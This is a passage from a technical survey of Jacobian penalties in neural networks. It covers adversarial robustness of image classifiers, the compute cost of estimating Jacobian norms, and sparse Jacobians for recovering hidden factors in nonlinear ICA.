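where the gradient's norm is the dual one. Robustness therefore needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small ω, and a penalty at the data points directly controls only the gradient. Nobody can compute ω exactly for realistic networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling, which makes their bound a heuristic rather than a guarantee.

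### The experiments of 2017 to 2019

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried double backpropagation as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in varied fonts (notMNIST). The penalized networks held up well against transferred attacks, which use the gradients of a different network. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better against attacks of strength up to 0.3, the level used in their training, but the penalized networks generally did better against stronger attacks. However, the penalized networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the target network's own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen the penalty's strength by its performance against transferred attacks, so the comparison favoured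 that kind of robustness.

Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained networks normally, then trained them further with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class scores. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network. The table gives the average size of the smallest change that altered the predicted class, as a fraction of the image's norm.

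| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST change needed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 change needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
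| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The class-score penalty does much better than the loss-gradient penalty here, as the example with the scores 10x and −10x suggests. Its lead over adversarial training is less informative because that baseline used only one-step attacks and hardly improved on ordinary training. The penalized MNIST network was also less stable away from the data, with an average Jacobian norm of 0.032 at the original images and 0.055 at the images DeepFool altered.

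Hoffman and colleagues applied their penalty throughout training, estimating the Jacobian's Frobenius norm with random projections. On MNIST, the penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 98.9% without it. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115 to 4.0 and accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. They then tested the networks against two attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient-sign steps within a fixed limit, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. On MNIST, the penalty alone gave more robustness than adversarial training against both attacks.

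This baseline was also weak, because it trained on one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD attack could change a pixel by 32/255, or about 0.125. Preliminary tests on ImageNet also showed a gain against both attacks, but no visible gain against random noise.

### Gradient masking

A network may withstand a gradient-based attack because its gradient is a poor guide to the harmful changes that exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. In the one-dimensional network above, for example, an attacker who relied on the slope at zero would expect to travel 10 units. Gradient masking is the main objection to small-gradient defences, because the penalty shrinks the quantity that many attacks use.

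Ross and Doshi-Velez found an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled network's loss gradients were often so small that they were rounded to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they tested the network on adversarial images generated against another network.

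Adversarial training has the same problem if its attacks are too simple. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained against FGSM at 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with different loss functions and search methods, including one that uses no gradients. It has been the standard test since its introduction in 2020. The initial evaluation covered more than 50 defended models and, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), found lower robust accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

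*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning scored about 56% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 5% for ordinary training. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient-based components, the scores were 16.71% and 15.42%, so nearly all of the advantage disappeared. The early work on Jacobian penalties also used older attacks, such as PGD and DeepFool, and may overstate the benefit in the same way.

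### Smooth activations and the ImageNet comparison

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the loss-gradient penalty with stronger tests. They trained a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image classifier, with a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, which is the right norm for attacks that limit the change to each input coordinate. They compared this method with adversarial training that used three PGD steps per batch.

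| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Against attacks of size 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as much computing time per batch. The gaps in accuracy were smaller at 1/255 and 2/255, but they may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255 throughout.

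The gradient penalty's success depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an older convolutional classifier, and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version reached 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack and the GELU version 30.00%. With adversarial training, the ReLU version reached 31.60% and the GELU version 32.64%. The penalized ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered images also collapsed, to 16.94%, so its failure was visible without an attack rather than hidden by gradient masking.

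Double backpropagation needs second derivatives, and the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. In the formula J = W₂DW₁ for a small ReLU network, the matrix D records which hidden units are on. A slight change to a unit's offset moves its kink but leaves D the same, so the penalty has zero gradient with respect to the offsets. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives this result for a related penalty. Training can flatten the slope at a data point, but the penalty does not push a nearby kink further away.

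Several checks suggest that the Swin result is not an effect of masking. Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The penalized network's accuracy was 54% on images altered using its own gradients and 63.59% on images altered using the adversarially trained network's gradients. If its own gradients had been misleading, the other network's would probably have worked better.

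The objection about larger steps is still partly valid. At the original images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and nearly the same curvature. Along the path towards an attacked image, the penalized network's curvature rose much faster than the adversarially trained network's, and its loss and gradient ended up higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the unaltered images. Overfitting would explain why it nearly matches adversarial training at 1/255 but falls behind at 4/255.

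One remedy is to also penalize curvature, as the higher-order contractive autoencoder did for an encoder. A related penalty compares the loss at a random mixture of two perturbed images with the same mixture of their losses. These two values are equal if the loss is linear in that region. Finlay and Oberman instead measure how much the loss changes over a short step along the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.15 crosses the kink and gives an average slope of 3.4, whereas the derivative at zero is 0.1. Finlay and Oberman report that networks trained this way also withstand gradient-free attacks.

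### Penalties and adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries different norms, combines the penalty with adversarial training, or applies it outside classification. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalizes the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which belongs to the most sensitive class score. The penalty improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, so gradient masking may explain part of the gain under attack.

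*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) adds a Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian to adversarial training with PGD. When the penalty had a small weight, the Jacobians still grew during training. The paper also warns against shrinking the Jacobians to zero, because classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse.

The penalty has a more direct effect in regression, where there is no decision boundary. *Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality* (2026) trains a network to map one distribution of points onto another. A Jacobian penalty reduced the largest observed ratio of output change to input change from 11.4–18.5 to about 5.7, under both random and PGD perturbations.

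In these results, no penalty alone beat multi-step adversarial training under AutoAttack. The closest comparison on small images is again from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gradient penalty scored 39.60% and adversarial training 42.05%, though the penalized network was more accurate on unaltered images, 77.74% against 69.81%. PGD, a weaker attack, overstated the robustness of both networks by about seven points compared with AutoAttack.

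### Legibility of the input gradients

People often explain a classifier's decision by displaying its input gradients as a picture of the pixels that matter. In ordinary networks, these pictures tend to look like noise. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradient penalty made these pictures smoother and easier to relate to the digit, but they describe this as a qualitative impression.

They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at images that attacks had altered until the network classified them as a different digit. On MNIST, the participants saw the attacker's chosen digit in 16.4% of the images made against the penalized network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The differences in how reasonable the participants found the networks' mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The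 study did not include adversarial training.

On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the strength of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. The average correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary network and +0.56 for both the adversarially trained network and the one trained with the penalty. Adversarial training therefore concentrates the gradients on edges as much as the penalty does.

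They then trained a network to align its class-score gradients with the image's edges, without penalizing the size of the gradients. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the location of the gradients seems to contribute to robustness. But when they aligned only the absolute values, the network learned gradients whose sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it was not robust. These flips don't appear in a map of absolute values, so such a map can follow an image's edges even when the network is not robust.

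### Fewer dependencies or weaker ones

The dependencies became weaker. For the public Swin models, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the loss gradient from 3,892 to 37, or from about 0.026 to 0.00025 per input value. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty made the MNIST Jacobian about 30 times smaller, but shrinking every entry by the same factor does not remove any dependencies.

The evidence for fewer dependencies is much weaker. An L1 penalty should favour sparse gradients, yet Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found more near-zero values in the adversarially trained network than in the one with the L1 penalty. Most of the difference was in the green colour channel, and they could not establish why. When they doubled the penalty on that channel, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%.

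Even a sparse loss gradient would not imply a sparse Jacobian. An entry of g can be zero because a pixel's effects on different classes cancel, or because the network is already confident. If different pixels matter in different images, the network may still use every pixel overall.

Whether a sparse gradient is more robust depends on the attack. Of the two gradients in the earlier table, the sparse one is safer when an attacker can change every coordinate a little, but the spread-out one is safer when the attacker can make a large change to one coordinate. Jakubovitz and Giryes found a related effect on MNIST, where their Frobenius penalty did worse than the loss-gradient penalty against an attack that alters one pixel at a time. They attribute this to the difference between the norm they penalized and the one the attack targets.

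## What a Jacobian penalty costs to compute

Two of the penalties described so far take little compute. The contractive autoencoder's penalty has a closed form because the encoder has a single layer. The loss-gradient penalty needs only one extra backward pass because it differentiates a single number, the loss. Neither shortcut works for the Jacobian of a deep network with many outputs, where an exact penalty can make training about a thousand times slower. Random sampling avoids this slowdown for the Frobenius norm, but not for the L1 norm, which is the one that favours sparsity.

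### Passes, time and memory

Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to each step of a program, in one of two directions. Forward mode takes a direction v in the input space and computes the Jacobian J times v, which is the rate at which the outputs change along v. If v has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, Jv is column j of J. Reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, takes a set of weights u on the outputs and computes uᵀJ. This is a single row of J when one output has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Hill and Dalle (2026) point out in *asdex* that a full m × n Jacobian therefore takes n forward passes or m reverse passes.

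Computing a full Jacobian takes one reverse pass per output or one forward pass per input, so the faster direction depends on the shape of the matrix. An image generator with 10 latents and 150,528 pixel values needs 150,528 reverse passes but only 10 forward ones. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) and *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) both count one reverse pass per output when they estimate the computation a full Jacobian requires. For a generator like this, reverse is the slower direction.

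With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, both directions take a lot of computation. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of 4,000 units, and therefore 8 million weights. Evaluating it takes about 8 million multiplications, and an ordinary training step takes about 24 million, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many as the forward pass. Each row of the Jacobian takes another 8 million, so the full matrix takes 8 billion. Differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights then requires a backward pass through the whole computation that produced the Jacobian, which adds about 16 billion. The total is 24 billion multiplications per example, 1,000 times as many as in an ordinary training step.

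The Jacobian's million entries take up 4 megabytes at 4 bytes each. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of all 1,000 passes, which at the hidden layer are 1,000 vectors of 4,000 numbers, or 16 megabytes. For a batch of 100 examples, these become 400 megabytes and 1.6 gigabytes, and a deeper network needs the larger amount for every hidden layer. Since the penalty is a sum over rows, a program can process a few rows at a time and then discard them, but this saves only memory.

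*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that the second round of differentiation, which differentiates the Jacobian itself, was the main measured bottleneck even in experiments on systems of about ten dimensions.

### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

Let the entries of v be independent standard normal variables. The average of vⱼvₖ is then 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, so

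average of ‖Jv‖² = average of Σⱼₖ (JᵀJ)ⱼₖ vⱼvₖ = Σⱼ (JᵀJ)ⱼⱼ = ‖J‖².

The last step uses the trace formula from the first section, so a single forward pass with a random v gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, whatever the size of the matrix. A reverse pass with a random u works the same way.

Random signs can replace the normal variables because the products have the same averages. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), the sign vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a squared length of 8, and the other two give 0. The average is the correct value, 4, but each estimate is off by 4.

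When the probe vector has normal entries, the variance of the estimate is 2Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values of J. The standard deviation is 141% of the true value for a matrix of rank one, but 14% for the 100-by-100 identity matrix, because the errors in 100 equally important directions mostly cancel. Low-rank Jacobians, which contractive training tends to produce, are therefore the hardest to estimate from one probe.

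Hoffman and colleagues use reverse mode with a random vector of length 1 and multiply the result by the number of outputs, C. Fixing the length removes one source of noise. They prove that, for any network, the variance of the estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. With ten classes, the standard deviation is at most 122% of the true value for one image and about 12% for the average over a batch of 100 similar images. Gradient descent averages out much of the remaining noise over many steps. In their MNIST experiments, one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using one random vector takes one backward pass instead of 1,000.

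The measured overheads are small. Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For neural simulators, which predict a physical system one time step at a time, *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) finds that its regularized losses add only a small overhead and take less compute than training on ten-step predictions. Random probes can also estimate more complicated penalties on such simulators, and Pervez and Locatello (2026), in *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts*, use them for two penalties without storing a full Jacobian. One penalizes the difference between J₂J₁ and J₁J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of successive steps, and the other penalizes a related property of each Jacobian.

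### Why the L1 norm is harder

It might seem that we could estimate the L1 norm by adding up the absolute values of the entries of Jv instead of their squares. But if r is one row of the Jacobian, r·v is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation ‖r‖₂. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so

average of |r·v| = √(2/π) ‖r‖₂.

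This is the row's L2 norm, up to a constant. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both give 0.80, although their L1 norms are 1 and 2. Using more probes does not distinguish them, because the distribution of r·v depends only on the L2 norm of r. Summed over the rows, the penalty can push entire rows to zero, so that some outputs do not depend on any input, but it does not reduce the number of inputs that affect each remaining output.

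*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) searches for the rotation of an encoder's latents that makes the observed variables depend on as few latents as possible, so it needs a measure that changes under rotation. A random-projection estimate of the Frobenius norm has the same average for every rotation, so it can't guide the search. The paper also rules out replacing the observed variables with dense random mixtures of them, because a mixture depends on every latent that affects any variable in it. Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm over the L1 norm for their robustness penalty because it can be written as a trace, which lets random projections estimate it with little computation.

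### Cauchy probes and sampled entries

One way to recover the L1 norm is to use a probe c whose entries are independent standard Cauchy variables, each the ratio of two independent standard normal variables. Then r·c has the same distribution as ‖r‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy variable, so the L1 norm sets the scale of the result, as the L2 norm does for normal probes.

However, |r·c| has an infinite average because extreme values are so common in a Cauchy distribution. We instead take its median over many probes, which approaches ‖r‖₁ because half of all standard Cauchy values lie between −1 and 1. With K probes, the relative error is about π/(2√K), so a 10% error takes about 250 probes. In the 1,000-by-1,000 example, this saves only three quarters of the passes. The gradient is also noisy, because it comes from whichever probe gave the median, and that probe may have very large entries.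 The geometric mean of |r·c| also converges, but *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1* notes that it is non-convex, which complicates optimization.

A simpler method is to compute a few randomly chosen columns exactly. If we pick one of the n columns uniformly at random, n times its L1 norm is an unbiased estimate of the L1 norm of the whole matrix. For the identity matrix, any column gives the exact answer. But if one column out of 1,000 contains all the nonzero entries, the estimate from a single draw is zero with probability 99.9%. Sampling rows works the same way.

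In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues sample matrix rows instead of using the full matrices. With 2,048 latents, this cut the time per step from 700 to 93 milliseconds and peak memory from 27.8 to 11.4 gigabytes. The average correlation between recovered and true latents fell slightly, from 0.821 to 0.809. With 128 latents, sampling was slower, taking 43 milliseconds per step compared with 7.5 for the full matrices. These steps adjust only a rotation, and the Jacobians come from regressions on neighbouring data points. Training a whole network with a Jacobian penalty would also require differentiating through the network, so the savings could be different.

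### Sparse probes

A probe can also change a few inputs at once. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, use such probes to train networks that translate one kind of image into another, where a sparse Jacobian helps to single out the right translation. Their probe z has S nonzero entries in random positions, each drawn from a normal distribution. For a D × D Jacobian, they write ‖J‖₀ for the number of nonzero entries and prove that

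‖J‖₀ ≥ (D/S) · average of ‖Jz‖₀ ≥ [1 − (S − 1)(T − 1)/(2(D − 1))] · ‖J‖₀,

where T is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row.

An output responds to the probe if the probe changes at least one of the inputs it depends on. The output counts only once even if the probe changes several of those inputs, so the method undercounts nonzero entries. The probe rarely changes more than one of them if the rows and the probe are both sparse. With D = 1,000 inputs, T = 10 nonzero entries per row and a probe that changes S = 20 inputs, the estimate is at least 91% of the true count. If a row is full, T is 1,000 and the lower bound is negative, so it is uninformative. For a full matrix, the estimate is one twentieth of the true count.

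This matters because an untrained network usually has a full Jacobian. In an experiment on rotating handwritten digits, Shrestha and colleagues used images with 1,024 pixels and S = 102. With these values, the lower bound is positive only if no output depends on more than 21 inputs. The correct solution easily meets this condition because each output pixel copies one input pixel, but a fully connected network does not meet it at the start of training.

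The bound also applies to a count, whereas the loss that Shrestha and colleagues actually train on uses an L1 norm and replaces the derivative with a finite difference:

average of ‖(g(x + δz) − g(x))/δ‖₁,

where g is the network and δ is a small step, 0.01 in their image experiments. The L1 version still favours sparsity when the bound is useless. Take a row of 1,000 ones and a row with a single entry of 31.6, which has the same L2 norm. An exact L1 penalty is 32 times as large for the full row, and a penalty based on dense normal probes is the same for both. With S = 20, the sparse-probe penalty is about 7 times as large for the full row.

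Each probe takes one extra evaluation of the network, and training needs only ordinary first derivatives. In simulations with 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, Shrestha and colleagues found that increasing S reduced the variance steeply but increased the bias roughly in proportion to S. On the digit task, their sample images show wrong translations with S = 1 and much better ones with S = 100.

### Colouring when the zeros are known

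If we already know which entries are zero, we can compute the others exactly in fewer passes. Two columns that have no nonzero entries in the same row can share a forward pass, because each output then responds to at most one of them. Grouping columns this way is a graph colouring problem, and each colour needs one pass. Hill and Dalle give the example of a function that takes 1,000 numbers and squares the difference between each pair of neighbours. Each output depends on one odd-numbered and one even-numbered input, so two passes are enough. More generally, a Jacobian whose nonzero entries lie on b adjacent diagonals needs b colours, however large it is.

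Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-complete, so programs use heuristics, as *An Introduction to Using Software Tools for Automatic Differentiation* explains. A single full row is a worse problem, because then no two columns can share a colour. Grouping rows and using reverse mode avoids this, but neither approach helps when a matrix has both a full row and a full column, as *Revisiting Sparse Matrix Coloring and Bicoloring* (2025) illustrates.

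Sparse differentiation requires the Jacobian's pattern of zeros. According to *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2025), research on sparse differentiation goes back 50 years, and early methods relied on the user to supply the pattern. The software that Hill and Dalle describe finds it by tracing which inputs can reach which outputs through the program. It does this once, before training, and the pattern holds for every input. The software may mark some entries as possibly nonzero when they are always zero, but it never marks an entry as zero if it can be nonzero.

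This guarantee makes colouring a poor fit for penalties meant to create zeros. In the two-unit ReLU network from the first section, half of the Jacobian's entries are zero at the input (2, 1), but those entries can be nonzero at other inputs, so a safe pattern has no zeros. The same is true of most fully connected networks. If we assumed a sparser pattern, the results would add together entries from different columns, and two large entries with opposite signs could cancel. Colouring is more useful when the function's design limits which inputs each output depends on, as in a simulation where each point interacts only with its neighbours.

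### Restriction to active coordinates

In sparse autoencoders, the positions of the zeros change with the input but are easy to find. A TopK activation keeps only k latents active for a given token. Except in rare near ties, a small change to the input leaves the inactive latents at zero, so their rows of the Jacobian are zero. If the inactive upstream latents are also held at zero, their columns can be dropped too. With 32,000 latents on each side and k = 32, this leaves 1,024 of about a billion entries.

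*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends this restriction for large models, along with closed-form expressions for the remaining block. It cites Farnik and colleagues' finding that training with such a penalty takes about twice as long as ordinary SAE training. The L1 norm of the block is computed exactly, without random probes, but it leaves out the effect of switching on an inactive latent, even if that effect is large.

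The table compares the methods for an m × n Jacobian. The counts exclude the final backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the weights.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Passes needed | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Jacobian | Every entry, so any norm | m reverse or n forward | Time and memory grow with the matrix |
| Normal probe, squared values | Squared Frobenius norm | 1 per probe | Does not favour sparsity |
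| Normal probe, absolute values | Sum of the rows' L2 norms, times √(2/π) | 1 per probe | Cannot distinguish sparse rows from full ones |
| Cauchy probes with a median | L1 norm of each row | About 250 for a 10% error | Noisy gradients |
| Randomly chosen columns or rows | L1 norm | 1 per column or row | Can miss a few large columns or rows |
| Sparse probes with finite differences | Approximate L1 norm, if rows are sparse | 1 evaluation per probe, plus 1 shared | Underestimates full rows |
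| Colouring | Every entry | 1 per colour | Needs a known pattern of zeros |
| Active coordinates | Every entry between active latents | At most k, or a closed form | Ignores inactive latents |

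## Sparse Jacobians for recovering hidden factors

A picture of a triangle may have a thousand pixels but only a few hidden factors, such as the triangle's width, height, rotation and shade. Researchers want to recover these factors from the pictures without labels or knowledge of how the factors produce the pixels. Sparse Jacobians have a firmer basis here than in the applications covered so far, because there are theorems about when a sparse Jacobian leads to the true factors.

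### Why the factors are ambiguous

The usual setting is nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), in which an unknown function f maps statistically independent factors s = (s₁, …, sₙ) to observed variables x = f(s). A learner fits its own function f̂ and factors ŝ to many samples of x. It can't determine the order or units of the true factors from the data, so the goal is for each fitted factor to be an invertible function of exactly one true factor. If the assumptions guarantee this, the factors are identifiable.

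Independence alone does not guarantee that a model recovers the hidden factors. If s₁ and s₂ are independent standard normal variables, then so are t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Any function of s₁ and s₂ can be rewritten as a function of t₁ and t₂, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. When the function f that maps factors to data is linear, assuming that the factors are not Gaussian avoids this problem. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) explain in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* that this does not work when f is nonlinear, because a model can reshape each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the result and then undo the reshaping. The new factors have the same distributions as the original ones but are mixtures of them.

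A preference for sparse Jacobians can distinguish the true factors s₁ and s₂ from the rotated factors t₁ and t₂. Suppose that x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂. The Jacobian with respect to the true factors has two nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 2, while the Jacobian with respect to the rotated factors has four nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 2.83, so the preference selects the true factors. But if x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂, the true Jacobian has four nonzero entries and the rotated one has two, so the same preference selects the wrong factors. A theorem that guarantees recovery of the true factors therefore has to assume restrictions on which factors affect which observed variables.

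### The structural-sparsity theorem

The support of a Jacobian is the set of positions (i, j) where the entry is nonzero for at least one input. F is the support of the true function's Jacobian, Fᵢ is the set of factors in row i of F, and |F| is the number of positions in F. F̂ and F̂ᵢ are the corresponding sets for the fitted function. Because the support covers all inputs, a Jacobian that is sparse at every input can still have full support.

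Zheng, Ng and Zhang assume that the fitted model reproduces the distribution of x exactly, with independent factors. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. Invertibility: f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so there are as many observed variables as factors.
2. Variation without cancellation: for each i, there are |Fᵢ| points at which the rows i of f's Jacobian span all vectors that are zero outside Fᵢ. Let T(s) be the matrix of derivatives of the true factors with respect to the fitted ones. There must be a constant matrix T with the same support as T(s), such that multiplying each of those rows by T gives a vector that is zero outside F̂ᵢ.
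3. Sparse fit: |F̂| ≤ |F|.
4. Structural sparsity: for each factor k, there is a set of observed variables whose sets Fᵢ have only k in common.

Under these conditions, each fitted factor is an invertible function of exactly one true factor.

Here is a function that meets every requirement on f itself:

x₁ = s₁ + ½ sin s₂, x₂ = s₂ + ½ sin s₃, x₃ = s₃ + ½ sin s₁.

Only s₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only s₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only s₃ affects both x₂ and x₃. The function is invertible because the sine terms change at most half as fast as the factors. The first row of the Jacobian is (1, ½, 0) when s₂ = 0 and (1, −½, 0) when s₂ = π, and these two vectors span all vectors whose third entry is zero. The other rows work the same way.

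If the last two equations become x₂ = s₂ + ½ sin s₁ and x₃ = s₃, the support shrinks from six positions to five, but structural sparsity fails because s₁ and s₂ always appear together. If both are standard normal, rotating them gives another model with the same five positions and the same data. In the original example, the same rotation would enlarge the support from six positions to eight. Identifiability therefore depends on the pattern of the zeros as well as their number.

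The proof starts from the chain rule, which gives J_f̂(ŝ) = J_f(s)T(s). Because T(s) is invertible, we can pair each true factor with a different fitted factor that affects it. If there is no cancellation, an observed variable that depends on a true factor also depends on every fitted factor that affects it. F̂ therefore contains a relabelled copy of F, and by the sparse-fit condition F̂ contains no other positions. Suppose that the fitted factor paired with s₂ also affects s₁. Structural sparsity supplies an observed variable that depends on s₁ but not on s₂. This variable would depend on the fitted factor through s₁, which would add a position to F̂ outside the copy of F, so the fitted factor cannot affect s₁.

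### A rival model that is just as sparse

The theorem would be false without the ban on cancellation. A linear version of the example shows why:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂, x₂ = s₂ + s₃, x₃ = s₁ + s₃.

With standard normal factors, each observed variable has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1. The following model gives the same variances and covariances, and therefore the same distribution:

x₁ = 1.41t₁, x₂ = 0.71t₁ + 1.22t₂, x₃ = 0.71t₁ + 0.41t₂ + 1.15t₃.

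This Jacobian also has six nonzero entries, but t₁ mixes s₁ and s₂. Its L1 norm is 5.62, compared with 6 for the true model, so minimizing the L1 norm would select the wrong factors. The entry linking x₁ to t₂ is zero only because s₁ and s₂ move by equal and opposite amounts when t₂ changes.

The theorem doesn't cover this linear function, because the rows of its Jacobian are constant. But nonlinear functions have the same kind of alternative solution, given by the Darmois construction. It builds independent factors one at a time, the first from x₁ alone, the second from x₂ given x₁, and so on. Its Jacobian is triangular, with at most n(n + 1)/2 nonzero entries. For three variables that is six, the same number as in the sine example, and only the ban on cancellation excludes this construction.

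Zheng, Ng and Zhang say this condition is almost always satisfied with enough data. It seems more restrictive than that, since the Darmois construction is available for any smooth, positive density. The construction is less of a problem in large, very sparse systems. If each of 100 observed variables depends on five factors, the true Jacobian has 500 nonzero entries, while the construction's triangular Jacobian can have up to 5,050.

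### Tests of the theorem

Zheng, Ng and Zhang trained an invertible network on 10,000 simulated samples with an L1 penalty. They scored recovery by matching each fitted factor to a true one and averaging the correlations, so 1 means perfect recovery. Over ten runs, the average score was higher with structural sparsity than in the baseline, and it stayed stable as the number of factors grew, while the baseline's fell. However, the baseline used data from a different kind of function, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

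The penalty also applied to the Jacobian of the inverse function, which maps observed variables to factors, whereas the theorem concerns the function from factors to observed variables. The inverse of a sparse matrix is often full. In the sine example, the true Jacobian has at most six nonzero entries, but its inverse generally has nine.

They also trained on 25,000 images of triangles and found latents that visibly controlled rotation, width, height and grey level. They take this as a sign that the conditions may hold in practice. But the method worked on these images even though structural sparsity apparently fails for them. Any pixel that changes when the triangle rotates must be inside the triangle for some rotations, and its value there is the grey level. Every pixel that depends on rotation therefore also depends on grey level, so no set of pixels isolates rotation.

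Images also have far more pixels than factors, which violates the invertibility condition. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the identifiability result to this case.

### Three dots and local recovery

In 2021, Rhodes and Lee tried an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of image generators, without a theorem to support it. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which tend to make the columns of the generator's Jacobian orthogonal. Orthogonality determines the rotation of the latents if the factors have effects of different sizes. If two factors have equally strong effects, any rotation of the two still gives orthogonal columns, and the L1 penalty is meant to choose among these rotations.

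Rhodes and Lee's main test used 64-by-64 images of three identical black dots. The six factors were the horizontal and vertical positions of each dot. The models had ten latents and trained on 300,000 batches of 64 images. Estimating the Jacobian by finite differences raised the training time from about 45 minutes to 2.5 hours. A penalty that was too strong made the model collapse, so they chose a moderate weight and increased it gradually from zero.

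With the penalty, the Jacobian at a given image separated the movements of individual dots into different latents, which the ordinary VAE did not do. Rhodes and Lee also measured how well each latent matched a single factor. In small neighbourhoods, where each factor differed from a central value by at most 1% of its range, the penalized models scored significantly higher. Over the whole dataset, they detected no difference.

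The definition of the support helps to explain this. A dot can appear almost anywhere, so almost every pixel depends on all six factors for some image. The support is therefore nearly full and structural sparsity fails, even though the Jacobian at any one image is sparse. The penalty can separate the dots within an image, but it doesn't ensure that a latent represents the same dot in every image.

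Rhodes and Lee expect the penalty to help little when the factors all affect the same part of the image, as with several joints of one robot arm. When they tiled four pictures of a robot arm into one image, the penalty helped assign the four arms to different latents.

### Recovering the dependency graph

The support is a graph with an edge from each factor to each observed variable it affects. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues prove that this graph can be identifiable even when the individual factors are not. Under conditions similar to 1–3 above, any fitted model that matches the data has the same support as the true model, apart from the order of the factors. This is the main theoretical argument for treating a fitted Jacobian's support as a dependency graph.

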